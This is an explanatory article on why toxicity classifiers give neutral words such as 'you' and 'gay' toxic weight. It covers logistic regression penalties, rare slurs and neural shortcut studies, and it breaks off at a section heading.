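# Using word-importance scores to find spurious associations in toxicity classifiers

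## Toxicity classifiers, word importance, and the case of "you"

A toxicity classifier is a program that labels comments as abusive ("toxic") or not, often by giving each one a score between 0 and 1. Websites use these classifiers to find insults, threats and harassment when there are too many comments for their staff to read. Developers train a classifier on comments that people have already judged, and it learns to rely on wording that tends to appear in the toxic ones, some of which is harmless. To see which words a classifier relies on, researchers compute importance scores, which measure how much a word contributes to the output, either for one comment (a local score) or over a whole dataset (a global score).

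In *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020), a student project at Stanford University, Rastogi, Mofid and Hsiao plotted the most important words of several toxicity classifiers. In one plot, the pronoun "you" had the same level of importance as "bastard" and a homophobic [slur]. They point out that all of these words had low importance. However, "you" is one of the most common words in English and appears in "thank you".

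### What the classifiers compute

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that human readers have labelled 1 for toxic or 0 for non-toxic. It works on numbers, so the text must first be converted. The simplest way is a bag of words, which lists how often each vocabulary word occurs in a comment and ignores word order. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as more comments contain the word. In the textbook version, this factor is log(N/n) for a word found in n of N comments. "You" therefore starts out with a smaller value than a rare slur.

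Logistic regression gives every word one weight. To score a comment, it multiplies each word's value x by that word's weight w, adds the products and a constant b to get z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and converts z into a probability that the comment is toxic, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A positive weight raises this probability and a negative weight lowers it. Training finds weights that make the probabilities fit the labels. Since a word's weight is the same in every comment, it can serve directly as a global importance score. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also learns one weight per word, but its training finds the boundary with the widest margin between toxic and non-toxic comments.

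Neural classifiers have no such list. They usually start from word embeddings, which represent each word by a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. GloVe is a widely used set of ready-made embeddings. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the embeddings one word at a time and updates an internal state as it goes, so word order affects the result. A bidirectional LSTM does this from both ends of the comment. BERT-type models, named after a network that Google released in 2018, compute a new vector for each word from all the words around it. Their developers first train them to fill in missing words in large amounts of ordinary text, then train them further on labelled comments. None of these networks contains a single number for the effect of "you", so someone has to choose a method for computing one.

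### The experiment

Rastogi and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier can do well with few labelled comments if those comments are artificially multiplied. They were not looking for misjudged pronouns. They used about 158,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled for six kinds of abuse, and counted a comment as toxic if it had any of the six labels. About 10% were toxic. After setting aside a test set, they drew 5% of the training comments as their small training set. They do not give its exact size, but it must have been under 8,000 comments, of which fewer than 800 would be toxic at the overall rate.

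They enlarged the small set with backtranslation and Easy Data Augmentation (EDA). Backtranslation paraphrases a comment by running it through Google Translate into another language and back. One pass through Spanish doubles the set. EDA makes nine altered copies of each comment by swapping or deleting words at random, replacing some with synonyms, or inserting synonyms. The students then trained logistic regression and an SVM on TF-IDF values, and a bidirectional LSTM on GloVe embeddings. For comparison, they also trained each model on the full training set.

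The table gives the results for the two kinds of classifier in which they noticed "you". Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier finds. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic.

| Classifier and training data | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, small set | 0.677 | 0.527 |
| Logistic regression, small set plus Spanish backtranslation | 0.708 | 0.576 |
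| Logistic regression, full training set | 0.801 | 0.724 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, small set | 0.756 | 0.686 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, small set plus EDA | 0.771 | 0.711 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, full training set | 0.816 | 0.795 |

"You" scored as high as the slur in the logistic regression that used Spanish backtranslation, and the students report the same result for the LSTM that used EDA. These were middling classifiers; the logistic regression missed about 42% of the toxic comments in the test set. The tie may therefore come as much from underweighting the slur as from overweighting "you", since a slur that occurs in only a handful of training comments may get a low weight. Even with equal weights, a single "you" adds less to the logistic regression's sum than a single rare slur in the same comment, because TF-IDF gives "you" a smaller value.

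### What the study leaves open

The students suggest that "you" scored as it did because it often appears in the same sentence as a toxic word, which would lead the classifier to associate it with toxicity. They say this "could be" the reason, but they did not test it. They do not report how often "you" occurs in toxic and non-toxic comments, or whether removing it from a comment changed the prediction.

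Their other example is "wasted", which also came out as toxic. They suggest that the word may appear alongside toxic words, or that the classifier may be reacting to its colloquial sense of "drunk". An importance plot looks the same in either case, so a test would have been useful here.

It is also unclear what the scores are. For logistic regression, the plots presumably show the weights. For the LSTM, there are several ways to compute word importance, which can disagree, and the students do not say which one they used. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the second appearance of "you" confirms the first or results from the method they chose.

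The augmentation may also have contributed. EDA does not replace stop words (very common words, on a standard list that includes "you") with synonyms. Across nine altered copies of an insult, a synonym may replace the insulting noun in some, while "you" remains unless random deletion removes it. This would associate "you" with the toxic label more strongly than the original comments did. It is unclear whether this happened, because the students discuss "you" only for two classifiers trained on enlarged data and do not say how important the word was in the ones trained on the full set.

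Text cleaning causes a smaller problem. The students removed special characters, and "you're" appears as "youre" in their printed examples. A bag-of-words model treats "youre" as a separate word with its own weight, so the score for "you" may not reflect many insults of the form "you're a …".

### Where the comments and labels come from

Most of the evidence about toxicity classifiers and their faults comes from two collections of comments. The students used one of them, the Wikipedia Talk comments, which came from a project of the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes how the project drew two samples from 63 million comments posted between 2004 and 2015. One sample was random. The other, about twice as large, came from comments that users wrote around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. At least ten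 crowd-workers, people who do small paid tasks online, judged each comment.

A majority of the judges saw a personal attack in 0.9% of comments in the random sample and 16.9% in the sample from around the blocks. More than 97% of the attacks in the combined set therefore come from users whom Wikipedia blocked, many of whom were presumably quarrelling with another editor. The students give a sentence that sounds like part of such a quarrel as an example of their augmentation: "how can you block me when you're just an editor". The judges often disagreed with each other; their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

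Those figures are for the personal-attack labels. The toxicity labels come from a companion set, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, for which several crowd-workers judged whether each of more than 100,000 comments was a toxic or a healthy contribution. The students used a version that Jigsaw later released for a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. That version has 159,571 training comments, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Each comment is labelled yes or no for toxicity and for five subtypes, such as threats and insults, according to the majority of its annotators. A comment that six out of ten people found toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all ten found toxic.

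The questionnaire for personal attacks asked whether an attack was aimed at the recipient of the message (for example, "you suck") or at a third party ("Bob sucks"). Insults on a discussion page often contain "you" because they are addressed to someone, but so do polite requests, and most comments on these pages are civil.

Civil Comments is much larger. Its comments come from a service of the same name that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017 and made its archive public when it closed. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had people rate about 1.8 million of these comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. About 8% of the comments were labeled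 toxic. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which social groups the comment mentions, because earlier classifiers had scored identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim" as toxic in themselves.

Each comment was usually seen by three to ten raters, but some were seen by thousands, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The published label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, which preserves some of their disagreement. Raters did not see the comment that a reply was answering, according to the TensorFlow catalogue entry, so they had to work out from the reply alone who "you" was and whether that person deserved what was said.

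### Moderation in 2026

For most of the past decade, the best-known toxicity classifier was Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free online service that returned a toxicity score for any short text. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says the service will end after December 31, 2026, with no help for users who need to migrate, because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

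The data will remain in use after the service ends. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's Kaggle competitions, which drew on both collections described above. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with a fixed list of categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that take the moderation policy as a written instruction, so their operators decide what counts as a violation.

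The big platforms are moving in the same direction. Meta wants AI to do more than 90% of its review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that The News International relayed in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, hopes that large language models will remove fewer posts by mistake and explain their decisions better, but warns of built-in biases and trouble with sarcasm and coded language.

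Early reports conflict. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers in its latest tests. These claims could both be true, because an average over all posts doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes cluster around particular words, which is the kind of problem at issue with "you".

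### Three questions about one pronoun

It is not obvious why "you" got a positive weight, even if it appears beside insults. Logistic regression fits the weights of all words together, so when the insult in a comment has its own weight, it is unclear what "you" adds.

The weight on "you" may or may not be a fault. If people on discussion pages mostly address their insults directly to each other, "you" carries some real information about abuse, and a classifier that ignored it might do worse, though it might also flag fewer harmless comments. Researchers disagree about when such an association is spurious, meaning that the classifier should not rely on it.

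The LSTM's score for "you" may not reflect what the network does with the word, because the score comes from an additional calculation. A weight in a logistic regression, by contrast, is a number that the classifier itself uses.

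## How a linear classifier gives a neutral word a toxic weight

Sharing sentences with toxic words is not enough to give a word a toxic weight. "The" and "a" share sentences with toxic words too, and most comments that contain "you" are harmless. Rastogi and colleagues suggested that "you" scored as toxic because it often shares a sentence with a toxic word, but that can't be the whole explanation. A small invented example shows what else is needed.

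Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 comments and can use only two words, "you" and one slur. The non-toxic comments that contain the slur might quote it or object to it.

| The comment contains | Toxic | Non-toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slur and "you" | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| The slur without "you" | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| "You" without the slur | 27 | 243 | 10% |
| Neither | 63 | 567 | 10% |
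| All comments | 170 | 830 | 17% |

In these comments, "you" is associated with toxicity only through its association with the slur. Comments with the slur are toxic 80% of the time and comments without it 10% of the time, whether or not they contain "you".

### Counting one word at a time

Of the 350 comments that contain "you", with or without the slur, 91 are toxic and 259 are not, so the odds of toxicity are 91/259, or 0.35. For comments without "you", the odds are 79/571, or 0.14. The ratio of these odds is 2.54, and its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is 0.93. The log odds ratio measures the marginal association between "you" and the toxic label, which is their association when all other words are ignored. It is on the same scale as a logistic regression weight because the sum z that a logistic regression computes is the logarithm of the odds.

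The association depends on how often "you" appears in toxic comments compared with non-toxic ones. The word appears in 80% of the comments with the slur and only 30% of those without it, so the association is positive even though 74% of the comments with "you" are harmless.

Suppose instead that "you" also appeared in 80% of the comments without the slur. It would still appear with the slur in the same 80 comments. But the odds of toxicity would now be the same with "you" (136/664) as without it (34/166), so the log odds ratio would be zero, as is roughly the case for "the".

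The naive Bayes classifier works this way, one word at a time. It assumes that words occur independently of each other within the toxic comments and within the non-toxic ones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) classes it with logistic regression as a linear classifier because both add up a contribution from each word. The Bernoulli version looks only at whether a word is present. Here the presence of "you" adds 0.54 to the log odds and its absence subtracts 0.39, so the word's weight is the difference, 0.93, which is its marginal log odds ratio.

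The slur gets a weight of 3.58, the logarithm of 36, because the odds of toxicity are 4 with the slur and 1/9 without it. Naive Bayes then adds the two weights as though the words were independent evidence. It gives comments with both words an 87% chance of being toxic, when the true figure is 80%, and comments with only "you" a 16% chance instead of 10%.

### Fitting both words together

Logistic regression fits all its weights at once. In this example, it gives the slur a weight of 3.58 and "you" a weight of exactly zero, with a constant of −2.20. With the constant alone, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1/9, a probability of 10%. Adding 3.58 multiplies the odds by 36, to 4, a probability of 80%. These probabilities match the true shares of toxic comments in all four rows of the table, so no other weights could fit better.

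The zero reflects the conditional association, which is how "you" and the label go together among comments whose other words are alike. Jurafsky and Martin's 2024 draft of the same textbook illustrates the difference between the two classifiers with an extreme case, the same feature entered twice. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, while logistic regression splits the weight between the two copies.

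A logistic regression does not have to give "you" a toxic weight just because the word co-occurs with slurs and is more frequent in toxic comments. In practice, though, neutral words often get one. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a logistic regression to 10,662 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. "Spielberg" got a strongly positive weight, and "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, got a larger negative weight than "failure". The classifier gave the names these weights even though it could also use the words in the reviews that express praise and blame.

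The invented example avoids this result because it is unrealistically simple. The classifier's input includes every slur, training doesn't penalize large weights, the only slur appears in plenty of examples, and the classifier doesn't need to consider combinations of words. Relaxing any of these conditions can give "you" a positive weight.

### When the classifier cannot see the slur

Developers often drop words that occur fewer than some minimum number of times, which removes rare slurs from the vocabulary. If the slur in the example is dropped, "you" is the only word left, and logistic regression gives it a weight of 0.93, the same as naive Bayes does.

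Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In linear regression, leaving out a variable adds its effect, multiplied by how closely the two variables go together, to the coefficient of the one that remains. The slur raises the share of toxic comments by 70 percentage points. It occurs in 22.9% of comments with "you" and 3.1% of comments without, a difference of 19.8 points. Multiplying 0.70 by 19.8 gives about 13.8 points, the gap in toxicity between comments with "you" (26.0%) and those without (12.2%).

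The rule does not hold exactly for logistic regression. In *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) warn medical researchers that a logistic weight can change when they add a second variable, even if the two variables are unrelated. This happens because the scale of logistic weights shifts as the model explains more of the outcome. In their simulations, this complication disappeared when the first variable had no effect of its own. The word "you" has no effect of its own here, so the missing slur accounts for all of the 0.93.

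The missing variable need not be a word. A threat or a sneer can consist entirely of ordinary words, and a bag of words cannot record what makes it toxic. If people address such remarks to someone, "you" is one of the few signs of them in the word counts.

The classifier can also miss only some of the slurs. People who expect a filter use odd spellings, and the classifier treats each spelling as a separate word. Suppose half the slurs in the example, chosen at random, have spellings that the classifier doesn't recognise. Fifty comments then move from the top two rows of the table to the bottom two. Among comments with no recognisable slur, 19% of those with "you" are now toxic, compared with 11% of those without it. Logistic regression gives "you" a weight of about 0.6 and the slur a weight of about 3.0.

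Recognising half the slurs removes only about a third of the weight on "you" because few comments contain a recognised slur, and "you" makes no difference within them. The weight therefore depends mostly on the other 950 comments, which include those with hidden slurs. This harms people who write "you" in comments with no slur, because their comments now score about 19% when only 10% of them are toxic.

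### What a penalty on large weights does

Most people who train a logistic regression on text do not simply look for the best fit. They add a penalty on large weights, usually the L2 or ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Training then minimises

total loss + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …),

where the loss is a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant b usually goes unpenalised, as Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes. He calls regularisation, the general name for such measures, essential in document classification, where there may be tens of thousands of words and fewer documents than that.

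The ridge penalty changes how the classifier divides weight among words that occur together. If two words always appear together, such as the two halves of a fixed phrase, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Without a penalty, weights of 3.58 and 0 therefore fit as well as 1.79 and 1.79. The ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 12.8 for the first pair and 6.4 for the second, so it favours the equal split. Zou and Hastie's 2005 paper on the elastic net, a related penalty, proved that any strictly convex penalty, including ridge, gives such words equal weights. The proof uses squared-error loss, but the same argument applies to logistic regression.

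The two words together also get more weight than one of them would get alone, because ridge penalizes the square of each weight, so splitting a weight between two words lowers the penalty. In a worked example in *Ridge and Lasso 241024*, a variable had a ridge coefficient of 0.56 by itself. With an identical copy included, each of the two got about 0.35, for a total of 0.69.

The penalty still favors splitting the weight between "you" and the slur, even though they do not always occur together. When λ is 1, lowering the slur's weight from 3.58 to 3.48 reduces the penalty by 0.35, while raising the weight on "you" from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.005. Lowering the slur's weight makes the fit worse, but a small weight on "you" can offset part of this because 80% of the comments with the slur also contain "you". The next table shows the result of fitting the original 1,000 comments with penalties of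 different strengths.

| λ | Weight of the slur | Weight of "you" | "You" as a share of the slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 3.31 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.31 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 39% |
| Extremely large | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 50% |

The last row can be worked out by hand. A very strong penalty keeps all the weights close to zero, so every comment gets a score of about 17%, the overall share of toxic comments. At that rate, 59.5 of the 350 comments with "you" would be toxic. The actual number is 91, a surplus of 31.5. For the slur, the expected number is 17 and the actual number is 80, a surplus of 63. Each word's weight is its surplus divided by λ, so "you" gets half the weight of the slur.

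Dividing these surpluses by the 1,000 comments gives 0.0315 and 0.063, the covariances of the two words with the toxic label. Covariance increases with both how common a word is and how informative it is, and "you" is three and a half times as common as the slur. It also doesn't account for other words. Zou and Hastie show that the same is true of their method under a very strong ridge penalty, when it treats the variables as though they were independent. A logistic regression with a strong penalty therefore weights each word mostly on its own, as naive Bayes does.

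Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give a reason to doubt that choosing the λ that predicts best on held-out comments avoids the problem. They studied linear regression on data with two parts, a core part that determines the label and a spurious part that is only correlated with the core. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious part, they replaced the core with one drawn independently and checked whether the output still followed the original label.

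This reliance was zero on average without a penalty, rose as λ grew, and fell again for very large λ because the whole output shrank. The weight of "you" in the table rises and falls in much the same way. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, given enough data and a core whose components are uncorrelated, the λ with the lowest test error lies in the range where the reliance is still rising. The test data contain the same correlation as the training data, so the spurious part helps the model predict them. The proof assumes normally distributed data, which word counts are not, but they found a similar pattern in experiments with coloured digits. Tuning λ for accuracy therefore can't be relied on to bring the weight of "you" down to zero.

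### Stopping the training early

Gradient descent, a common training method, starts with all weights at zero and improves them in small steps. At each step it moves every weight in proportion to that word's current surplus. If the constant starts at the value that gives every comment a score of 17%, the first step moves the weight of "you" by 0.0315 times the step size and the weight of the slur by 0.063 times the step size. This is the same two-to-one ratio as under a very strong penalty.

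In later steps, the slur's weight grows and accounts for more of the toxic comments that contain "you". The surplus for "you" shrinks and then turns negative, so the word's weight falls back towards zero. Training is often stopped early to prevent a model from fitting the noise in its training data. If it stops before the weight has finished falling, "you" keeps part of its early weight.

Stopping training early generally resembles adding a penalty on large weights. For linear regression, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares training for a time t with using a ridge penalty of strength 1/t. It proves that, for every t, the expected error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights.

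However, the starting value of the constant matters. If it also starts at zero, every comment begins with a score of 50%, which is far too high. The expected number of toxic comments with "you" is then 175, the surplus is −84, and the first step gives "you" a negative weight. This is corrected only gradually, as the constant adjusts. A word as common as "you" is especially affected by the starting value because it occurs in so many of the non-toxic comments whose scores have to come down.

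### Rare slurs

The slur in the example occurs 100 times, but many real insults occur only once or twice in a small training set. If a slur appears only in toxic comments, a larger weight always improves the fit, so without a penalty its weight would grow without limit. Hastie describes the same problem in datasets whose variables completely separate the two classes. The penalty limits the weight, and limits it more when the slur occurs in fewer comments. If λ is 1 and 10% of other comments are toxic, a slur that occurs in ten comments, all toxic, gets a weight of about 3.0, while one that occurs in a single comment, also toxic, gets 0.8.

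Now suppose that each of the 100 comments with a slur contains a different slur. With the same mild penalty (λ = 1), "you" gets a weight of 0.81, while the slurs in toxic comments get weights between 0.63 and 0.77. "You" outweighs them even though the classifier can see every slur. Each slur appears in too few examples to get a large weight, but "you" appears with 80 of them, so it gets some of the weight that would otherwise go to the slurs.

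Real data lie between the extremes of one slur used 100 times and 100 slurs used once each. The toxicity of each comment and the position of "you" are the same at both extremes. A weight on "you" close to that of a slur may therefore reflect how varied the insults are in the training data rather than how people use the pronoun.

### Short comments and TF-IDF

The example counts a word as present or absent, but many classifiers use TF-IDF values. By default, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, rescales the values in each comment so that their squares add up to 1. If all words had equal values before this step, each word would have a value of 0.25 in a comment of 16 different words and 0.125 in a comment of 64. "You" therefore has a higher value in a short comment than in a long one.

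If toxic comments tend to be short, as one-line insults are, "you" can have a higher average value in them even when it appears in the same share of toxic and non-toxic comments. The value of "you" then correlates with the toxic label, and part of the word's weight reflects comment length. The same would happen with other common words. But long comments are more likely to contain "you" at least once, which has the opposite effect, and finding out which effect is larger requires checking the data.

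Small values also make the penalty stricter, so a λ that looks mild can be fairly strong for text. A word with a value of 0.2 needs five times the weight to contribute as much as a word with a value of 1, which makes its penalty 25 times as large. If both words in the example had a value of 0.2 wherever they occur, a λ of 1 would act like a λ of 25, which falls between the third and fourth rows of the table of penalties.

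### Insults that need "you"

So far "you" has had no influence of its own, but it may have some in combination with other words. Many insults are much more likely to be toxic when they are aimed at the reader. A linear classifier cannot represent this directly, because "you" adds the same amount to the score of "thank you" as to the score of "you idiot".

If only 2 of the 20 comments in the first table with the slur but not "you" were toxic, their toxicity rate would be 10%, the same as in comments without the slur. "You" would then make a large difference only in comments with the slur. Logistic regression without a penalty would give "you" a weight of 0.51 and the slur 2.63. It would score comments with only "you" at 13% and comments with only the slur at 56%, although the actual rate for both is 10%.

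Adding a third feature that equals 1 when both words are present fixes this. The new feature gets a weight of 3.58, and the two single words get zero. For logistic regression, someone has to design such combinations by hand, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, or generate them in bulk, for instance by adding every pair of neighbouring words to the vocabulary. In this example, the weight on "you" stands in for something real about abusive language, so it is harder to say whether the classifier is wrong to use it.

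### Which of these happened in the 2020 study

Since the students' word counts are missing, this explanation is inferred from their description. Their small training set contained 29,978 different words. Spanish backtranslation raised this to 33,460 and doubled the set, which still had fewer than 16,000 comments. With about twice as many weights as comments, the data alone cannot determine the weights, so a penalty or something like it is needed to select one of the many possible solutions. The students trained their logistic regression with scikit-learn, which applies an L2 penalty by default. They do not report the setting, but if they kept the default, words that occur together probably shared weight.

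This account fits the students' observation that augmentation raised the importance of the top words to about the level they saw with the full training set. A fixed penalty would have this effect because a second copy of every comment doubles the loss without changing the penalty.

The other strong candidate explanation is that each slur was rare. The few toxic comments in the small set probably contained many different insults, and backtranslation may have added to the variety. A slur translated into Spanish and back can become a different insult, while "you" usually stays "you". This would split the slur's examples between two words but double the examples of "you".

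Disguised spellings probably played a smaller part. The students knew that people disguise abusive words and used search patterns to restore the usual spelling of some of them, though such patterns rarely catch everything. The slurs in the plot evidently had vocabulary entries, so missing entries cannot explain their low weights. Missing entries for other insults could still have raised the weight of "you".

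The combination of "you" with an insult could also have contributed. The students trained another classifier on the full training set, which was 20 times as large as the small one. With the same λ, the penalty would matter much less, and each slur would have far more examples. If the penalty and the rarity of slurs gave "you" its weight, "you" should fall well below the common slurs in that classifier. If the weight comes from insults that need "you", it should stay high until someone adds the combinations to the vocabulary.

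## How neural classifiers learn the same association

A neural classifier can learn the same association as a logistic regression on single words. Unlike the regression, it can also learn that "you" matters next to an insult and not in "thank you", but it learns to use context only if this reduces its errors on the training data, and sometimes the word alone works just as well.

### Why nothing corrects the mistake

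Suppose every training comment with the word "gay" also contains an insult and is toxic. A network could learn to attribute the toxicity to the insult, to "gay", or to some mixture of the two. All of these fit the training data, and only a harmless comment that contains "gay" would show which one the network learned.

Training changes a network in proportion to p − y, where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic and y is its label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless). If a harmless comment containing "gay" gets a prediction of 0.9, the difference is 0.9, and training lowers the prediction strongly. If a toxic comment containing "gay" gets the same prediction, the difference is −0.1, and training raises the prediction slightly. Without harmless comments containing "gay" in the training data, no updates counteract the association between the word and toxicity.

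Classifiers built at Jigsaw scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as highly toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues attributed this to too little data, which leaves the model with "no error signal" that would force it to distinguish between uses of a word. They called the fault identity term bias, meaning that a classifier performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on those containing others.

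### Adding the missing harmless comments

Dixon and colleagues tested the explanation by training a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in all comments, "homosexual" was four times as common, and "feminist" was equally common in both.

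About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training set had the same proportion, it contained roughly 640 comments with "gay", of which about 370 were toxic, so the network saw some harmless uses. But toxic comments tend to be short, so few of the harmless ones may have been short statements like "I am a gay man".

The team then added harmless passages containing the most affected terms until, within each range of comment lengths, comments with each term were toxic no more often than comments in general. They copied the 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were non-toxic; a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. By the rounded figures above, about 3,000 of the passages would have been for "gay" alone.

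For comparison, they trained a control network with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times, because results vary from run to run, and tested them all on ordinary comments and on 77,000 artificial ones. They made the artificial comments by inserting identity terms into templates, half of them toxic ("I hate all …") and half harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything").

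| | Original data | Random passages added | Harmless identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of false-positive differences | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of false-negative differences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The third row is the sum of the differences between each term's false-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the network flags, and the rate for all terms together. The fourth row is the same sum for the share of toxic comments that the network misses. The sums are too large for one run with about 50 terms, so they presumably cover all ten runs. If so, a term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage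 points with the original data and about 10 with the harmless examples added.

Both sets of added passages were the same size, came from the same source and had the same label, so the improvement cannot come from more data, more non-toxic text or the sober style of an encyclopedia. The random passages, which served as the control, made the results slightly worse. The improvement must come from which passages the team added, so the lack of harmless examples is a cause of the bias.

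However, the control does not separate the effect of the identity terms from that of comment length. The team chose harmless examples of the lengths that were missing, but does not say that it matched the random passages the same way. More than two thirds of the false-positive differences also remained, so either the added examples were not varied enough or the bias has other causes too.

The experiment also explains "gay" better than it explains "you". "You" is common in civil comments too, so a network trains on plenty of harmless uses. But it may lack harmless examples in short, blunt comments, which look most like insults.

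### How a neutral word comes to resemble an insult

Since a network has no list of word weights, the association must be stored somewhere else. One place is the word's embedding. The simplest neural classifier averages the embeddings e₁, …, eₙ of the n words in a comment and computes

z = v·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b,

where v is a list of weights as long as an embedding, and v·e means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If training can also adjust the embeddings, each step adds η(y − p)v/n to the embedding of every word in the comment, where η is the step size.

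Training therefore moves the embeddings of words in a toxic comment in the direction of v, and those of words in a harmless comment the opposite way. For a word like "the", these movements largely cancel out. An insult and a neutral word that occurs mostly in toxic comments both move mostly towards v, so their embeddings become more alike. A word's total movement over the dataset is determined by its surplus of toxic over harmless comments. The same surplus determines the first step of a logistic regression, but here short comments count for more. If the developers keep the embeddings fixed, the layers above them can still learn to treat the insult and the neutral word alike.

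In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for this movement in RoBERTa, a BERT-type model. They took a sample of Civil Comments and removed every non-toxic comment that contained "people", so every remaining comment with that word was toxic. Then they fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa on the filtered sample.

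To see how the model's representation of "people" had changed, they fed it each of the 50,265 entries in its vocabulary on its own and recorded the average output of the last layer. They then found the entries whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for "people". Before fine-tuning, these neighbours included "women", "things", "person" and "citizens". Afterwards, they included "stupidity", "idiots", "coward" and "dumb".

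To quantify this, Chew and colleagues used a second classifier, trained on data without the planted association, to score the 100 nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning. The predicted probability of toxicity changed by an average of 28.7 percentage points. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on unfiltered comments, it changed by 2.8 points.

The model with the planted association correctly classified only 50.3% of ordinary comments containing "people", no better than guessing. A model trained on unfiltered comments correctly classified 82.2% of them.

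The change in neighbours could be a symptom rather than a cause, because the last layer of a toxicity classifier separates toxic from non-toxic text. Any word the model scores as toxic by itself will probably end up near other toxic words, whatever the reason. An experiment that restricted the movement gives better evidence. With a penalty on changes to RoBERTa's original weights, accuracy on ordinary comments with "people" rose from 50.3% to 80.9%. Accuracy on test comments with the planted association fell only from 86.5% to 84.8%, so the penalty did not simply prevent the model from learning.

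Chew and colleagues saw similar changes without planting anything. After fine-tuning, the neighbours of "Canada" changed from Spain, Australia and other countries to words like "hypocrisy" and "idiots", and "gay" also moved towards offensive words. Their sampling may have contributed. To get equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, they discarded about ten out of every eleven non-toxic ones. This removed most of the harmless uses of each word, the kind of use Dixon and colleagues had to add. In the balanced sample, 89% of the comments with "gay" were toxic.

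In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced how such a word affects the output. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names were in 0.3% of the reviews, putting the name associated with the opposite label into a test review reduced accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When they were in 1%, the model misclassified every test review altered this way. Even an imperfect association reduced accuracy, by 4 points when each name was in 0.1% of the reviews and a fifth of those had the opposite label.

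Eshuijs and colleagues then ran the model on reviews containing a neutral name, but replaced parts of its computation with those from runs with the actor's name. Most of the effect followed one path. The first layer adds information to the name, and near the end of the network a few attention heads (components that move information between word positions) carry it to the position where the model predicts the label. Replacing this path alone reproduced 57% of the change in accuracy for positive reviews and 69% for negative ones. The rest of the review plays little part in this path, although the network has access to it.

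### Deleting the word from the training data

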